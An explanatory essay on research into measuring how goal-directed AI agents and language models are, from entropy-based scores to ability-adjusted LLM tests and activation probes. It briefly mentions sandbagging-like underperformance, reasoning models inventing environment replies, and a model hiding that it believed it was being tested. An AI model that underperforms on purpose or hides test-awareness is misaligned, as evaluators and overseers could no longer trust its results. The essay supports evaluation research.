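An experimenter can change what an action leads to and see how an agent responds, but only in one situation at a time. Several researchers have tried to turn such observations into a score for how goal-directed a system is. Many of these scores start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the view that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. We could also predict a device's behavior from its physics or its design, but for a complicated device it is often easier to ask what it is trying to achieve. Ronny Fernandez's definition of goal-directedness in terms of efficient prediction is close to Dennett's view, but neither idea by itself gives a numerical score.

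### Predicting a mouse at a junction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse comes to a junction with cheese on the left. To score the mouse, we proceed as follows.

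1. Choose a decision (left or right), a result (cheese or no cheese) and a utility function, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for none.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behavior that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. The resulting behavior is that of a Boltzmann chooser with some reliability β.
3. Find the β that best predicts the mouse's actual turns.
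4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

In symbols, the score is

max over β of the average of Σ [ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)],

where p is the probability that the Boltzmann chooser would take the same action, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over the mouse's decisions. With one decision and two options, a random guess has an accuracy of ln(1/2) = −0.693.

| The mouse goes left | Best β | Accuracy of the prediction | Score |
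|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinite | 0 | 0.693 |
| Nine times in ten | 1.10 | 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.325 | 0.368 |
| Half the time | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Never | Minus infinite | 0 | 0.693 |

The scores are logarithms, so they add up over repeated decisions. If the mouse goes left on nine of ten visits, its total is 3.68, which means that record is about 40 times as probable under the cheese-seeking model as under coin tosses.

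The algorithm finds β by repeatedly correcting a guess. It calculates how much utility a chooser with the guessed β would get, and raises β if the mouse gets more. The mouse that goes left nine times in ten gets an average utility of 0.8, while a chooser with a β of 0 would average 0. If the first guess is 0 and each correction equals the difference in utility, the next guesses are 0.80, 0.94 and 1.00, and they approach 1.10. In longer tasks, the algorithm also works backward from the last decision to calculate how much each earlier action is worth.

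In the bottom row of the table, a mouse that never takes the cheese gets the top score, which may look wrong. MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a goal is an accident. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for behavior that does worse than chance.

The top row has a more serious problem. A mouse with a habit of turning left also scores 0.693 if the cheese is always on the left. In the paper's example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the habitual mouse finds it half the time and scores 0, while a mouse that follows the cheese still scores 0.693. The formula can therefore distinguish a habit from a goal only if the goal's location varies in the data.

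### When nobody knows the goal

Often an observer suspects that a system has a goal without knowing which one. For instance, a recommendation program might be trying to influence its users' tastes, though nobody can say in what direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues compute the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. For the mouse, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the score, so only three cases matter: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring. In larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. The algorithm may not find the utility function with the highest score, so its result is a lower bound on that score.

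The class of utility functions has to be restricted, because if utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score, for the same reason that any policy maximizes some utility function over histories. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

The three rooms show how much depends on this choice. Suppose the agent starts in X with 10 coins and chooses three times whether to stay or move on. There are eight possible sequences of choices, so the maximum score is ln 8 ≈ 2.08.

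| Utility may depend on | Walks round once | Stays in X | Tosses a coin each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock the agent can't affect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The final room | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| The final room and the coins left | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |
| The moves | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0 |

Two of the eight sequences end in X. If the agent wants to end there, the walk has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/8, so its score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Adding the coins, which record how many moves the agent made, raises the score to the maximum because only one sequence ends in X with 7 coins. This high score rules out a coin-tosser but doesn't show which of the other three readings of the walk is correct.

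The measure also can't always distinguish a final goal from a step toward it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a later result only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result. Suppose a coding agent can influence whether its program gets released only by passing the tests. Its score for passing the tests will then be at least as high as its score for release. This helps an observer who can't watch long enough to see the final result, since evidence of a goal already appears in the steps toward it. But the score doesn't show what the agent would do if it could get the program released another way.

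MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent on a small grid, where it tries to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its goal-directedness score fell toward 0. Its score for the stated goal also fell as they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the agent always acted optimally, because more policies do well when the target is large. Its score with an unknown goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behavior better than its actual reward did.

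### How many goals a policy would serve

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is the probability that the second method produces the observed policy, divided by the probability that the first does. Xu and Rivera also sample *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because an agent usually has to plan ahead to collect them.

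The result again depends on what rewards can be attached to. Suppose the doors on the ring are free, and the reward is 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere. A deterministic policy specifies whether to stay or move on in each room. There are eight such policies, so choosing one at random gives each a probability of 1/8.

| Where the reward may fall | Score of "always move on" | Score of "go to Z and stay" |
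|---|---|---|
| On one of the three rooms | 0 | 2.67 |
| On one of the six ways to stay in or leave a room | 4 | 1.33 |

If only rooms can carry the reward, the best policy is to go to the rewarded room and stay there, so "always move on" is never optimal. If steps can carry it, half of the possible rewards are for going through a particular door, and the agent can only collect such a reward again by going round the ring. An agent that always moves on therefore looks aimless in the row for room rewards and more goal-directed than its rival in the row for step rewards. Choosing between the rows means deciding whether preferences about process count.

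These probabilities are hard to compute in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate them. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, then computed an optimal policy for a reward in half of them and used a random policy in the other half. Because the two kinds of policy are equally common, a policy that the classifier gives an 80% chance of having come from a reward scores 0.8/0.2 = 4. The most useful clue was whether a policy stays where it is. Policies that came from rewards stayed put less and visited states with more exits, as Alex Turner's work on keeping options open predicts.

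This clue can mislead because an agent that has already reached its target room will stay there, which by itself makes it look less goal-directed. Xu and Rivera present the correlation as evidence that their score is linked to power-seeking. The correlation does support that link, but they found it using rewards sampled at random, which is not how developers choose rewards.

### Ability and effort

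A model may do a task badly because it can't do better or because it doesn't fully try. Neither of the scores above separates these explanations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They first estimate what a model can do, then measure how much of that ability it uses:

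goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its ability allows − random result).

Suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, the model could build an 18 cm tower using its full ability, and it actually builds a 17 cm tower. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. A less skilled model that uses its full ability can score 1, even though its tower is shorter than a more skilled model's.

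Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. The researchers told it in the prompt that repeated measurements would help.

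To estimate ability, they asked the same model in separate runs to report the height of just one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks it measured as tallest. They took the average height of the simulated towers as the best result the model's ability allowed.

In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In one version, the model only had to name the best arrangement. In another, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The hardest version required measuring, planning and building.

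Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and went ahead without them, so its towers were uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect when they only had to build a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement.

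To test whether long prompts had made the models less accurate, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the complete task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its ability allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened its results. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers measured how persistently each rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests a stable difference among the models, at least on block-stacking tasks.

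The score assumes that the model tries hard on the subtasks. If it holds back there too, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. This could happen with a model that objects to a kind of work and does it badly instead of refusing, since it may also do the related subtasks badly. The score also assumes that the model sees how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always did, although in some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

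The score measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks goals. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, and a model with the goal of finishing promptly has a reason to stop measuring. The eight models also date from early 2025 or before. The researchers tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because those models often invented the environment's replies.

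### Cheese that the mouse can't reach

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises objections that apply to all of these measures, though it mainly targets the one based on entropy. Some of the objections concern cases where the agent can't affect whether it reaches its goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a wandering mouse behaves optimally. A stone with the goal of finding cheese does as well as it can by lying still. And if the cheese is a black hole that inevitably swallows the mouse, any behavior achieves the goal of reaching it.

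MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed toward a utility it doesn't affect, so their formula gives 0 in each case. Rajcic and Søgaard object that when 0 is also the highest possible score, all behaviors are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem if we read the score as an amount of evidence. Watching a mouse in an empty maze gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese. To get that evidence, we would have to put cheese in the maze.

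The black hole is harder to dismiss because its score depends on how the observer describes the result. The score is 0 if utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, but if the description also records which side the mouse fell in from, a mouse that always falls in from the left can score 0.693.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a measure that adjusts for ability could in theory handle the stone and the black hole. But in both cases the best possible result equals the random result, so the formula's denominator is 0 and the score is undefined. This seems acceptable as long as nobody reports such a case as full goal-directedness. The score is also too sensitive when the agent has only a little influence. If random building gives 15.0 cm and the best possible result is 15.1 cm, a 1 mm change in the tower's height moves the score from 0 to 1.

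### Which cheese, and when

Another objection is that behavior may not reveal exactly what a goal includes. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could distinguish a goal defined by a list of conditions from the same goal with one more condition, and say this is far from trivial in general.

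At a junction with cheddar on one side and nothing on the other, a mouse that goes to the cheddar every time scores 0.693 both for wanting cheddar and for wanting cheese. The observer can tell these goals apart by putting brie on the empty side. A mouse that wants cheddar still goes to the cheddar every time, but a mouse that wants any cheese has no reason to prefer either side. If it goes each way equally often, it scores 0 for wanting cheddar.

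This reply works for any pair of goals the observer thinks of, provided that they would lead to different actions in some feasible situation. It doesn't work for all pairs at once, because there is always another condition to add. This is rarely a problem for everyday prediction, since an observer who will only ever put out cheddar doesn't need to know about brie. It matters more for an AI system after its release, when its behavior may depend on the untested condition. In the cliff experiments, the narrower goal fitted the agent's behavior better than the true one did, so the highest-scoring goal isn't necessarily the one that will guide the agent elsewhere.

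### Two mice

MacDermott and colleagues model one agent in an environment that has no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that can also smell the cheese. If the mice compete, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When mouse A steps away from the cheese, mouse B has to judge whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and A may have stepped away because it expected B to wonder about this. Methods from game theory can analyze these interactions, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

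An observer can avoid much of this by treating B's current policy as part of A's environment. To see whether A's step away from the cheese serves the goal of getting it, the observer runs many rounds against the same B. Suppose B relaxes whenever A steps away, and A gets the cheese two moves later. The step away then fits the goal, although a measure based only on A's first move would have the sign for avoiding cheese.

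With this simplification, the score holds only for that opponent. If B learns to ignore the bluff, the same step becomes a mistake, and A's score falls even though A hasn't changed. The remedy is reasonable for a model that works alone with stable software, but less reliable for one that negotiates with other models, because they may change their behavior in response to it.

### Is the score objective?

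Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. They add that this follows from the intentional stance, since Dennett allows several equally good interpretations of one system if each predicts successfully.

The scores do depend on the observer's choices, as the ring shows. "Always move on" scores 0 or 4 on Xu and Rivera's measure, depending on where rewards may fall. But once someone states those choices, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number. A train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and we don't usually call it a matter of opinion. A score of 0.368 at the junction is a fact about how the mouse's turns relate to one possible goal. Reporting it as the mouse's goal-directedness is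 misleading unless the report also states which goal and variables were used.

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They propose that researchers stop looking for goals inside agents and instead run realistic simulations of many agents interacting, watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. This could reveal dangerous behavior without anyone naming a goal. But a researcher still has to decide what the agent is persisting at. An agent that knocks on the same door forty times is persistent if we describe its behavior as knocking, and perhaps also if we describe it as trying to get in. Researchers can distinguish the two only by changing the situation, for example by opening a window to see whether the agent climbs through it or keeps knocking.

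### Maps and plans inside a language model

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal workings might help where behavior doesn't provide enough evidence, because those workings could show which variables the system tracks. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, took this approach with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model that Andrews and Sarkar tested with bets. The model saw a text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time toward a goal. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

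The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model relying on a habit such as preferring to go right. Arghal and colleagues then added keys to see whether objects that merely look like goals would affect the model.

| Grid | What the model did |
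|---|---|
| A key opens a door that blocks the way | Took the key and reached the goal in every run |
| A key, but no door | Reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and took the useless key in 17% |
| Two equally short paths, one with a useless key | Took the key in 67.3% of runs |

With no door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were toward the key. On the grids with two paths, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The goal in the prompt still explains most of the model's behavior, but a rule like "pick up keys" seems to have competed with that goal. Those detours would count as mistakes under a single score for reaching the goal.

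The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a network's *activations* (the numbers it computes while it works) as input, to predict whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The hidden-layer probe tended to mark several neighboring squares as the agent or the goal, but even on the largest grids its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the correct square.

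They then used these decoded maps to interpret the model's mistakes. If the goal is to the right but the decoded map puts it higher up, moving up makes sense given what the model seems to have believed. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Their approach allows for a model's false beliefs, much as Everitt and colleagues' approach allows for its limited ability.

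The evidence for this reading is moderate. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so some wrong moves would match a blurred map by luck. The model's moves also fit the real grids better overall than the decoded maps, with averages of about 87% and 82.5%. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the moves fit the decoded maps better. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but considering more positions may also make it easier for a move to count as correct.

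The researchers trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Using activations recorded after the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before the reasoning and 25% for random guessing. For longer plans, the activations from before the reasoning worked better. With them, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But routes through a grid often continue in a straight line, so always guessing the same direction would also beat random guessing. The researchers tried to rule out that the probe was solving the mazes itself. They made it predict all the moves at once, and found that making it larger didn't consistently improve its predictions.

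A probe can find information that a model never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. Replacing activations in one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. So the experiment gave no evidence that the activations there, in any one layer, influenced the model's moves, even though the probes could read the map from them.

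Successfully replacing internal activity could show whether an agent prefers an outcome or an act. Suppose researchers find activity in our ring agent that seems to mark Z as its destination, and replace it with activity from a run in which the destination was Y. If the agent then goes to Y from any starting room and stops there, the activity represents a place to reach. If it instead stops after going through one door, wherever it starts, the activity probably represents a number of moves.

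### What a probe's designers look for

A probe learns from examples people have labeled, so its results can reflect its designers' idea of a goal. Xu and Rivera's work with language models shows the risk. They fine-tuned some versions of Llama 2 7B on every token of the answers to mathematics problems, and others on a single random token from each answer. They then trained a classifier to tell these versions apart by their activations. The classifier also correctly ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, with those trained on one token scoring highest, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all of them.

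Xu and Rivera regard learning from few tokens as analogous to learning from sparse rewards, and so as a sign of goal-directedness. The classifier found a difference that carried over to new data, but the difference is in how the models were trained, and both kinds of training teach a model to imitate the tokens of an answer. Someone who doesn't accept the analogy has no reason to read the score as a measure of goals. A better test would check whether high-scoring models are also the ones that change their actions when an outcome changes.

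Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals at all, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weaker support for their view than it seems, because two networks can do exactly the same thing with different weights, for example if their hidden units are in a different order. Running the networks on a few examples would probably have revealed the task. The experiment shows that probing raw weights works poorly, but it is weaker evidence against probing activations recorded while a system runs.

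Their other objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might search for something yellow without representing cheese, and still find cheese every time because nothing else in its maze is yellow. In that case, looking inside the mouse could help more than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If a probe found "yellow" but not "cheese", we could predict that the mouse would run to a lemon, which we couldn't tell from its behavior in the maze.

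Probes can also find meaningless patterns. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues report that several methods of explaining neural networks, including probes, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers who claim to have found a goal should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe can also recover the goal's location from that copy, it may only be picking up information in the prompt.

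### Where interpretability stands

Interpretability, the study of networks from the inside, has become less ambitious about complete explanations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning may reveal less. Another is that investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

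*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require researchers to choose labels in advance. One copy of a model is trained to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both are scored on how much of the original activation the second copy recovers. Anthropic used this method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Experimenters who change outcomes could use the method to notice when a model doubts the setup without saying so.

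The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey considers tools that turn activity into text promising, and Anthropic uses them in monitoring, but not yet as a main safeguard. The descriptions come from a language model that learned from human writing how to talk about minds. If a description of the agent on the ring included the phrase "wants to get back to X", researchers would still have to lock a door or move the coins to test whether the phrase predicts the agent's behavior.
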